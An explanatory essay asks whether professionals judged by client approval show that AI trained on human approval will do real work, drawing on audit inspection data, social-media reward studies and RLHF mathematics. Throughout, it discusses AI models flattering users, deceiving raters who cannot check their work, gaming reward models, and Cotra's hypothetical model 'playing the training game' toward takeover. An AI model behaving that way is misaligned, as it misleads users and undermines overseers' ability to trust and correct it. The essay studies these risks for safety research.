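# How Hard People Pursue Approval and How Hard AI Training Selects for It

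## Do professionals judged by approval show that approval-trained AI will do real work?

Companies train many AI models partly on human approval. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. Researchers disagree about whether this produces models that do good work or models that are good at appearing to do it. One reason for optimism is that human professionals are in a similar position. Clients and patients can seldom check a lawyer's or doctor's work, so they judge it by whether they are satisfied, yet most lawyers and doctors seem to do real work. But people may pursue approval rather weakly, as one motive among many, while training pushes towards it steadily over a huge number of attempts.

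An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are sound, and the company pays the fee. Its managers can see whether the auditor is courteous, answers email and finishes on time. It is much harder for them to see whether the auditor tested enough transactions, and some of them would rather not know. According to Smith School of Business' *Client Confusion*, audit firms have taken up marketing built on customer relationships, and when prices come under pressure, they tend to cut the time they allot to the audit.

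Still, many audits hold up when someone other than the client checks them. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a selection of audits each year and mostly faults those where the auditor gathered too little evidence for the opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) put the rate of such deficiencies at the four largest firms at 8% for 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rate at the next two firms was about a third. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions the 8% figure, estimating that the earlier trend would have given 17%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reported that inspectors found fault with 66% of audits of brokerage firms in 2025. However, a deficient audit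 does not mean that the accounts were false. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the industry's side, counts one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025. So auditors do real work, though how much varies a lot by firm and by who is counting, and they do it subject to inspection by a regulator that is not swayed by the client's approval.

### The argument and the reply

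In steps, the argument from professionals runs like this:

1. Clients judge professionals largely by approval, because they cannot check most of the work.
2. Most professionals do real work anyway.
3. An AI that learns from human approval is in the same position as those professionals.
4. So that AI will mostly do real work too.

The closest published argument is in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* (2019), by the economist Robin Hanson. Economists have written a lot about agents, people who are paid to act for someone else, and about what goes wrong when the payer cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson points out that this work typically assumes perfectly rational agents and still finds only modest losses. He doubts that a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune would do worse as the available managers got cleverer, and he thinks the burden of argument is on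 anyone who says AI agents are radically different.

For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and talked to contract theorists to find economic models in which the agent is more capable than the person who hires it. They found two papers. They also found that results depend heavily on the details of each model. This removes most of the support for Hanson's appeal to the literature, since economists can hardly have ruled out a problem they have barely modelled. It does not answer the comparison with actual professionals. The reply to that comparison consists of three claims against step 3, any of which could be true without the others.

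People seem to have many motives besides approval, though this is open to question. An auditor wants the client to be happy, but also wants to keep a licence, stay out of court and think well of their own work. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) notes that employees may believe in the company's mission, enjoy the job or just want the money, and contrasts them with a hypothetical "Sycophant" model that values approval but not truth. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) argues instead that approval is overwhelmingly important to most people, but that it takes a distinctive form in which they feel pride in following a norm even when nobody is watching. An ordinary reward signal, on this view, would teach only a desire to be noticed following it.

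Training also applies far more feedback than professionals receive. A client forms an opinion of an auditor perhaps once a year, while Cotra describes a training cycle of attempt, score and small adjustment that repeats millions or billions of times. This volume of feedback would be harmless if raters' mistakes were random, because they would mostly cancel out, but it matters when raters repeatedly err in the same direction.

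Training also changes the agent itself. A client's displeasure gives the auditor a reason that the auditor can weigh against others and reject, and plenty of auditors have lost an account over a finding they would not drop. A low score in training instead alters the strengths of the connections inside the network, and the model will use those altered connections for any weighing it does later. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's essay made much the same point about contracts, that people will delegate to AIs by setting what motivates them and that legal agreements will have little to do with it. The difference is one of degree, since praise and blame change human brains too. In 80,000 Hours' *Accidentally teaching AI to deceive us* (2023), Cotra leaned towards comparing training to a sped-up evolution rather than to learning within a lifetime, but was not sure.

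Someone who accepts all three claims may still think developers can keep the effect small, and there are three common proposals. Developers can use early stopping, which means ending training before the pursuit of high scores starts to damage the work, or going back to a version saved before it did. They can add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more the further the model's behaviour drifts from the original model's. Or they can limit compute, doing so little reinforcement learning that the model mostly keeps the habits it picked up from human writing.

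### How training on approval works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a base model, which has learned to produce fluent text by training on a large body of human writing. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. We write $\pi_0$ for the base model's policy and $\pi$ for the policy being trained.

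Suppose the prompt asks an accounting assistant whether a company's revenue figures look right. The model samples two responses. One calls the figures healthy and compliments the record-keeping. The other points out that two large sales have no contract behind them. A rater, who has a few minutes and no access to the contracts, picks the response that seems better. Once they have many such comparisons, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a score $\hat r(x,y)$, and developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

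$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))}}$$

A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance.

The next stage of training doesn't need human raters. The model being trained, called the policy, responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an update makes high-scoring responses a little more probable and low-scoring ones a little less. Each scored attempt is an episode. If the raters favored reassuring responses, the reward model has probably learned to favor them too, and the policy now learns this preference from the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) shows that reward models pick up flaws in human preferences and that policies can then learn them, but notes that other factors also contribute to flattery.

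The reward model's score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for approval, which is itself a proxy for the good work developers want. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, a danger usually called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, client satisfaction may track audit quality tolerably well while nobody aims at it, because careful auditors tend to be organized and prompt as well. But if a firm starts paying its partners by satisfaction score, they will find promptness easier to supply than care, and satisfaction will stop being a reliable guide to audit quality.

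To study this, researchers need a number for how far training has moved the policy. They use the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the base model reassures the client half the time and flags the missing contracts half the time, and after training it reassures 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. It would also be 0.37 if training had made the model flag the contracts 90% of the time, because divergence measures how much the model's behavior changed, not whether it improved. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare response common. If the base model had reassured the client only 1% of the time, an increase to 90% would be a divergence of about 3.8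 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used this scale to study Goodhart's law. Human judgement was too expensive, so, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* explains, they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The proxy score from the smaller models kept rising, while the "gold" score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell. This fall is called over-optimization. In the notation of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), gold reward at first grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, and declines beyond some $K^*$. Since the gold score also comes from a model, the experiment is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about where any commercial model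 sits on it.

### Pursuit and selection pressure

People arguing about professionals often confuse pursuit with selection pressure. Pursuit is an agent's own motive to obtain something, which can be strong or weak relative to its other motives. Selection pressure is the tendency of a training process to make higher-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the agent wants and even if it wants nothing.

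A process can select strongly for something without making people or models pursue it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but as Cotra notes, they mostly care about things like friendship and careers, even where these don't help them reproduce. Similarly, a model with no concept of a rater could learn to open its answers with compliments because such answers scored higher. Pursuit can also occur without selection. If a company instructs a finished model to get five-star ratings from customers but never trains it on those ratings, the model may work hard for approval within each conversation while its network stays unchanged.

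Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity*, shows what selection does with a judge who is sometimes wrong. Compare a rule of answering honestly with a rule of giving whatever answer the judge will believe correct. Where the judge is right, the rules give the same answer. Where the judge is wrong, the second earns the better rating. If the judge is mistaken on five questions in a hundred, honesty wins approval 95 times and pleasing the judge wins it 100 times, and training favours the pleaser on the strength of those five. (It may still fail to find that rule, if honest answering is easier to learn.)

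Professionals also face some selection for approval. Clients drop auditors they dislike, and firms promote partners who keep clients. But clients and firms make these choices rarely, and they choose among people who formed their motives elsewhere. So even if auditors pursue approval only weakly, that can reassure us only about agents whose motives have a similar origin. It leaves open whether a model under strong selection for approval comes to want approval.

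### Cotra's 2022 scenario

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) did much to shape the present form of this worry. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning, in episodes, on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles to business advice. The rewards are based on human judgement, though the judges may defer to an automatic measure, much as a boss may rely on sales figures when judging an employee.

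Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this recipe is enough to produce a model that can automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only basic, obvious safety measures. Under these assumptions, Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not, but calls the story simplified and very unlikely to happen exactly as told. The argument depends on judges making mistakes. Sometimes a misleading answer will earn Alex more reward than an honest one, and a model that understands its own training will do best by looking good to the judges and departing from their intent when that earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More careful raters help, but they also shift the rewards towards whatever they still miss.

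Cotra grants that students, employees and consultants do a mild version of this all the time, and that it isn't catastrophic. In the story the danger comes later, when many copies of Alex are working in the world and people can no longer follow what they do. A defender of the argument from professionals can therefore agree with Cotra about flattery and still dispute what it leads to. Since 2022 developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests rather than from raters' opinions. Interest has also grown in training on feedback from users as well as from paid annotators, according to *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge* (2024).

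## How strongly people pursue approval at work

The reply to the argument from professionals assumes that approval is only one of the things a professional wants, and not the strongest. A small model helps in judging how much protection that gives. Suppose an auditor cares about the client's approval and about craft, meaning the satisfaction of a job done properly. Approval has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 in the auditor's decisions, and craft has the remaining $1-w$. The auditor has noticed that two large sales have no contract behind them, and the client would rather not hear about it. A flattering report that leaves the sales out would gain 3 units of approval and cost 2 units of craft, so the auditor writes it only if

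$$3w > 2(1-w), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.4$$

An auditor with a weight of 0.3 reports the sales, because flattery would gain 0.9 and lose 1.4. This auditor quite likes approval and might write a warmer covering letter to get it, but won't omit a finding.

Now suppose the auditor gets much better at flattery, so that the same omission gains 10 units of approval. The threshold falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. The auditor with a weight of 0.3 now gains 3 and still loses only 1.4, and leaves the sales out. The auditor's motives are exactly what they were before. If flattery gains $a$ units of approval and costs $c$ units of craft, the threshold is

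$$w^* = \frac{c}{a+c}$$

which falls towards zero as $a$ grows. The effect on a whole profession can be large. If auditors' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a fifth of them would flatter when it gained 3 units, and two thirds would when it gained 10.

The threshold also depends on how much craft a person loses by faking. If the missing contracts were part of a fraud that would ruin the shareholders, leaving them out might lose 20 units of craft, and with a gain of 3 the threshold would be about 0.87. For a trivial matter that lost 0.2 units, it would be about 0.06. So we should expect people with mixed motives to flatter each other freely over small things and mostly refuse to over large ones, which seems roughly right for most workplaces. But mixed motives protect a client only while the gain from faking is small compared with what the person loses by it.

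The model treats approval and craft as separate wants. Steven Byrnes thinks they are largely the same want, and a strong one.

### Approval from people who are not in the room

Byrnes studies what brains find rewarding as part of his work on the safety of AI that would learn the way human brains do, which nobody has built yet. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he proposes that people have an innate reward signal for approval, which he calls Approval Reward, much as they have one for eating when hungry. It is strongest when two people are together and paying attention to each other. Each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The signal then generalizes to similar situations, including those where a person only imagines what someone absent would think. Byrnes estimates that this probably happens thousands of times a day in most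 people.

That would be a substantial motive, but the number is a guess, and the brain circuit he holds responsible is a hypothesis. The theory is also recent. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading and referring readers to his newer work on social drives.

One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor and signs up for a chemistry class. Reinforcement learning, at least in the forms that AI researchers use, has trouble explaining this. The student has never been a doctor, so no reward from being one has ever arrived to make chemistry attractive. Byrnes's answer is that the class feels good now, because the student's friends and idols would admire the plan and the student can imagine them doing so. Someone who saves for a car feels proud of saving long before there is a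 car. (He uses the same idea to explain why people accept that their values will change as they get older.)

If this is right, craft in the two-motive model may also be a kind of approval. The auditor's satisfaction in a proper job could come from imagining how an admired colleague would regard it. Approval would then have all the weight in the model, but the auditor could still be honest by choosing to please the colleague over the client. The imagined colleague knows whatever the auditor knows, so learning to write more soothing reports can help the auditor fool more clients but not the colleague. The thresholds still apply, so a large enough gain from the client can outweigh the colleague's imagined contempt.

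One commenter on the essay saw a similarity to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in which people want to be worthy of praise and judge themselves through an imagined impartial spectator. An auditor who did this could care a great deal about approval and still be hard to corrupt.

### Rewards that see only outward conduct

Byrnes doubts that ordinary AI training would produce this kind of pride. His *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible things, such as actions and their effects. He says this describes almost every reward in the AI literature, including those in RLHF, where the reward model receives an answer but not the policy's reasons for producing it. He argues that human social rewards depend partly on thoughts. A lawyer who considers padding a bill can feel ashamed before adding any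 hours, so the reward system can discourage the plan as well as the act.

The difference matters because a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying look the same from outside. Raters can only mark down the lies they notice, so training can favour lies they miss, as in Karnofsky's example of the judge who is sometimes wrong. Byrnes extends the argument to the goals the system would develop. He imagines a man in prison who tries to escape a few times and is harshly punished. He has learned something about the guards, but if a riot later left the front door open and a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect that lesson to keep him in his cell.

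One objection is that a simple rule such as "don't lie" should be easier to learn than a rule with exceptions. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning can already handle exceptions. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. This answers the claim that such exceptions are too complicated to learn, but it doesn't establish that every system will learn them. Byrnes admits that training often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy.

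His argument is mainly about future AI that gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learned from human writing, and in the essay on Approval Reward he grants that they behave, at least to some extent, as if they had something like it. He takes no side in the debate over whether that behaviour will last in more powerful models.

Byrnes doesn't accept that people pursue approval weakly, but he is no more reassured by the comparison with professionals than someone who does. To get similar results from an AI, a developer would need to copy the form that the desire for approval takes in people, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

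### Objections to Byrnes's account

The essay drew a long discussion, and several of the objections bear on how professionals behave.

A commenter complained that Approval Reward has no clear boundary, because if it can explain saving for a car, it can explain nearly anything. The commenter also found it hard to see what it predicts that a rival theory wouldn't. Another replied that psychologists broadly accept that people want social reward, and that the open question is how much and how often. When a different reader asked why the drive should be innate, Byrnes answered that it appears early in life and reliably, that people differ a lot in it, and that they can't stop caring about admiration even when nothing else depends on it. These are reasons to believe the drive exists, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it is "overwhelmingly important", which is the claim that would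 overturn the premise that people pursue approval weakly.

Other readers pointed to motives that don't seem to be about approval, like curiosity, playfulness and the pleasure of being good at something. An auditor may chase a discrepancy through three sets of books because it is annoying not to know where the money went. Byrnes agrees that approval is one of many dozens of innate drives, and that some of the others can also support long-term plans. His example is someone who is hungry and drives off to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it. The disagreement is therefore about how much approval matters relative to other drives, and nobody in the discussion had measurements of that.

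One reader suggested that concern for approval might not need a special drive, because any intelligent agent might adopt it as a sensible rule of thumb in a complicated world, like tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. Byrnes answered that an intelligent agent would also learn when to drop the rule. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he understands what they are for, he sometimes leaves them at home, with good results. By the same reasoning, if auditors were honest only as a rule of thumb, the most intelligent ones would need the closest supervision.

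The most worrying objection for professional life is that people can change whose approval they imagine. A commenter described deliberately replacing the abstract person whose approval had mattered to them with a fictional character of their choosing. The commenter then began to feel pride in selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and called the result a mess. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it suggests that people can replace an imagined colleague even if they can't fool one. It can also happen unintentionally. In a firm that admires partners who never lose a client, a junior auditor could end up imagining those partners' approval and feel proud of a tactful omission.

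A related complaint is that the norms themselves may be bad. One commenter cited Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues scorned him for urging them to wash their hands. The commenter argued that a doctor who cared about professional approval had good reason not to even consider the idea. Byrnes doesn't dispute the general point, and lists blame-avoidance, jockeying for credit and sycophancy among the effects of Approval Reward. Pride in following norms can keep members of a profession honest by its existing standards, but it doesn't improve those standards.

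### What likes do to people

Some of the best data on how people respond to approval come from social media, where platforms count approval and deliver it quickly. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) studied about a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people have money at stake.

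They borrowed a theory of how rats press levers for food. Posting again soon takes effort, while waiting means going without the likes that another post would bring. In a simple version, a person who waits a time $\tau$ between posts pays an effort cost $C/\tau$ and an opportunity cost $\bar R\tau$, where $\bar R$ is the average rate at which likes come in. The total is smallest at

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$$

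so the best wait halves if likes arrive four times as fast. The theory predicts that people will post more often when their recent posts have done well.

Lindström and colleagues found that Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or about eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. The learning model fit about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference. The researchers also sorted all the users into four groups by how they learned, and one group hardly responded to likes.

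A holiday or some other shared cause might also lead people both to post more and to receive more likes, so the team ran an experiment. It gave 176 participants 25 minutes to post memes as often as they wanted. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 2% to 20%, but the experiment makes it much harder to argue that likes merely coincided with more frequent posting.

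The researchers acknowledge that people also post to express themselves and build relationships. They mention an earlier study in which people wrote worse posts after receiving negative ratings, although a simple learning theory would predict better ones. People may learn less predictably from disapproval than from approval.

Five years later, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) provided a stronger test, using data from 2,696 users of Twitter (now X). The team explored the data from 1,138 users, then preregistered their analysis and repeated it on the other 1,558. Users tended to post again sooner when a post earned more likes than their recent posts had. The effect was small (regression coefficient −0.031), but the coefficient was close to zero in data the team simulated without reward learning. The basic finding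 therefore held up on another platform and among people who were mostly not popular, since half of the users averaged little more than one like per post.

Turner and colleagues found that Lindström's version of the theory fit less well than a model that combined learning from likes with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's usual rate whatever the response. Frequent posters showed more signs of habit than infrequent ones, and older users were slightly more habitual than younger ones. This is consistent with *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), which found that adolescents on Instagram learned from likes at a higher rate than adults did. In an experiment, adolescents also felt worse than adults when their likes fell. Likes therefore seem to matter most in adolescence, and most auditors are well past that age.

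Past approval may have shaped the habits of people who now ignore approval, so acting from habit doesn't show that approval is a weak influence. Turner and colleagues describe habits as beginning with actions that once brought a reward, which people then repeat until they become automatic. A senior auditor who ignores what this year's client thinks may still be following habits that approval from a manager or an earlier client helped form.

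### From posting more to posting differently

The worry about approval is that it changes the content of people's work. A doctor who only sees more patients because they are grateful has done nothing wrong. The closest evidence of a change in content concerns anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with 240 participants in all. They registered all four studies in advance. People whose expressions of outrage had met with a positive response became more likely to express outrage again, so approval changed what they said as well as how often they said it.

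According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, besides responding to likes and shares, people may express more outrage when their friends and followers do, because they pick up the local norm. People in politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. Perhaps people surrounded by angry posts already know that anger is welcome, so they learn less from another like than people in calmer networks do.

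People can also be wrong about the norm. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers saw more outrage in posts than the people who wrote them reported feeling. In experiments, this misreading led participants to overestimate how outraged the group was and to believe more strongly that hostile communication was normal there. If Byrnes is right that people act on the approval they imagine, a junior lawyer who overestimates how aggressive the partners want a letter to be may write an aggressive letter that none of them would have asked for.

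We can't estimate the auditor's $w$ from any of this. Posting a meme slightly sooner requires almost no sacrifice. In the two-motive model, the threshold is close to zero when the sacrifice is close to zero, so even a faint liking for approval would affect behaviour. The meme experiment therefore shows that people want likes, but we learn little from it about what they would sacrifice for them. Outrage is a better test because people who write angry tweets may sacrifice some accuracy or lose some friends, but we can't tell from a count of angry tweets how much they minded.

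Professional work also differs from social media in how people get feedback and what depends on it. An auditor rarely hears a client's opinion, and when it comes, it is mixed in with talk of fees and deadlines. There is also no running total to look at. This should make it harder to learn what pleases the client. But the client pays the auditor, which should give the auditor more reason to please, while most people lose no income when a post gets fewer likes. Because these differences have opposite effects, I would be wary of applying a percentage from one setting to the other.

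Ordinary adults adjust to approval without being told to, and some adjust much more than others. These more modest findings do carry over. Approval has moderate effects on posting even on platforms built around it, which fits the view that it is one motive among several. But those effects give us no reason to expect moderation from people for whom faking has become easy and profitable.

### Outside checks

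A rival explanation is that professionals do real work because other people make them. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences, clients can sue, and many professionals draw a salary that doesn't depend on ratings. Suppose flattery in the two-motive model also brings an expected penalty $k$, equal to the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow. The auditor now flatters only if $w > (c+k)/(a+c)$. With the original gain of 3 and cost of 2, an expected penalty of 3, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 units, raises the threshold to 1, so even an auditor who cares only about approval stays honest. The penalty has to keep up with the rewards of faking, though. If flattery gains 10 units, the same penalty gives a threshold of only about 0.42. Byrnes doubts that checks are enough on their own, because inspectors and judges are people too, and somebody has to keep them honest.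 He argues that institutions work because something like 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't, which leaves few enough cheats to catch. His evidence is mostly illustrative, including the failure of good constitutions to transform corrupt countries and a former boss, in his view a sociopath, who went on to run research at a major university. These examples suggest that checks need honest people behind them, but they don't show that honest people would stay honest without checks, and the audit inspections described earlier found plenty of thin work even among firms that knew an inspector might come. Checks and honesty probably support each other. But to the extent that checks explain why auditors behave well, their good conduct tells us little about a model that is judged only by the rater it learns to please.

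## How training turns small differences in ratings into settled behaviour

A model learns its raters' preferences through many small updates, each of which starts from the model the last one produced. A rater may not know that they slightly prefer reassuring answers, but the preference matters because training applies it repeatedly.

### One update

After each batch of scores, software adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to favour the answers that scored well. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats this as the most important fact about the cycle. If the accounting assistant now reassures clients a little more often, the next batch will contain more reassuring answers to reward.

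One common way to decide what counts as scoring well appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt (DeepSeek used 16). Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the update is roughly

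$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of answer $y_i$ fastest. The update moves the weights in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. DeepSeek's full version also limits how far one batch can move a probability and includes a KL penalty.

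When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes training push as hard on a tiny preference as on an enormous one. Suppose the model writes four answers, and the two reassuring ones score 5.1 while the two candid ones score 5.0. The mean is 5.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the scores were 9 and 1. Usually the answers also differ in clarity, length and accuracy, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the push towards reassurance. But the effects of unrelated differences tend to cancel out over many batches, leaving the effect of any consistent preference.

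### From 2% to 98%

The arithmetic is easier with an idealized step. Suppose training could change each answer's probability directly, by multiplying it by $e^{\eta \hat r}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta \hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y'\mid x)\,e^{\eta \hat r(x,y')}}$$

If reassuring answers all score $\Delta$ more than candid ones, each step multiplies the odds of reassurance by $e^{\eta\Delta}$. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by the same amount every time. With $p_t$ for the probability of reassurance after $t$ steps,

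$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + t\,\eta\Delta$$

If a model initially reassures the client 2% of the time, with $\eta = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, its log-odds of reassuring start at about −3.9 and rise by 0.1 a step. The rate of reassurance reaches 5% after 10 steps, 13% after 20, 29% after 30, 50% after about 39 and 98% after about 78.

The model in this example ends up reassuring almost everyone, although its raters are close to indifferent. Under the formula that links scores to raters' choices, a gap of 0.1 means that they prefer the reassuring answer 52.5% of the time. Someone checking for this bias would need about 1,600 comparisons before the excess over 50% was even twice its standard error.

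Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, a training method built on replicator dynamics reduces to the same rule. Evolutionary game theorists use the equations of replicator dynamics to model how a successful strategy spreads through a population, so "selection pressure" is more than a loose metaphor here.

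Real training runs are less regular than the example. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports on a small model trained on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, an increase in log-odds of about 2.2, or 0.04 per step, which is somewhat slower than in the example. After about 150 steps, accuracy levelled off at 50–54%, presumably because many of the remaining problems were too hard. Over the same period, the share of attempts with no valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. A model can learn to give an answer in the required form on almost any problem, but it can't solve a problem just because a correct solution would be rewarded. Reassurance is more like the required form, because the model can supply it on every prompt, so difficulty wouldn't stop it from becoming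 more common.

### Rare behaviours

In the idealized step, the log-odds rise equally fast for rare and common behaviours. The usual update is slower for rare ones, because the model learns only from answers it writes and seldom writes those. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) identifies this as a weakness of the standard policy gradient, which can take very long to increase an action that already has a low probability. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number sets the log-odds, the expected rise per step is

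$$\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

At 2%, this is about a fiftieth of the idealized rise. Reassurance would take about 570 steps to reach 50% instead of 39, and some 260 of those would go on getting from 2% to 4%. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, offsets part of this, because the standard deviation is also small when nearly all the answers are alike.)

Training can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. The model earned no reward under any of them, so it learned nothing, even though two of the methods ran for about five times as long as the others. All four methods succeeded in a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

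Language models normally give every possible answer at least some tiny probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out, so "never" in practice means too rarely to turn up during a run. A longer run is therefore more likely to produce a rare answer. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt has about a 10% chance of turning up in 100,000 attempts, but a 99% chance in five million.

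Training on other prompts can also make a rare answer more likely. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model failed 3,795 problems on all of its first eight attempts, then solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Some of that was probably luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row about two times in three. In contrast, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that when correct answers were unlikely at the start, training tended to make them even less likely, because it reinforced the answers the model already favoured. If a base model usually reassures clients and very rarely mentions missing contracts, the candid answer could disappear even though raters would have liked it.

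Compliments are common in human writing, so a base model will probably produce some in its first batch. It is much less likely to forge a consistent set of documents to explain two doubtful sales. We should therefore expect training on approval to produce flattery early, and elaborate deception later, if at all.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

So far, we have assumed that every reassuring answer is rated higher by the same small amount. In practice the difference varies, because some flattering answers are clumsy and some corrections are excellent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases sycophancy in this more general case. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the answers into those that agree with the belief ($a = 1$) and those that correct it ($a = 0$).

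They analyse the policy that would result from maximizing reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$. This policy is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescaled. The idealized step leads to the same policy after $t$ steps if $\eta t = 1/\lambda$, so a weaker penalty has the same effect as more steps. The change in how often the model agrees is then

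$$P_\pi(a=1) - P_{\pi_0}(a=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(a,\; e^{\hat r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ than corrections do. If we write $m_1$ and $m_0$ for those two averages, and $p$ for the base model's rate of agreement, the right-hand side becomes $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$. Sycophancy therefore grows if $m_1 > m_0$ and shrinks if $m_1 < m_0$. Shapira and colleagues add that the effect almost vanishes when the base model is confident enough that $p$ is close to 0 or 1. This holds for a fixed amount of training, but as the earlier example shows, a rate of 2% gives little protection against 78 steps.

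When optimization is weak, only average scores matter, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. As optimization gets stronger, a few exceptional answers can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so light training makes the model agree more. But once optimization is strong enough that $1/\lambda$ passes about 0.3, the high-scoring corrections make the model agree less than it did at the start. If corrections scored higher on average but a few flattering answers had the highest scores, light training would reduce sycophancy and strong training would increase it. A developer who sees sycophancy fall under light training therefore can't assume that it will keep falling with more.

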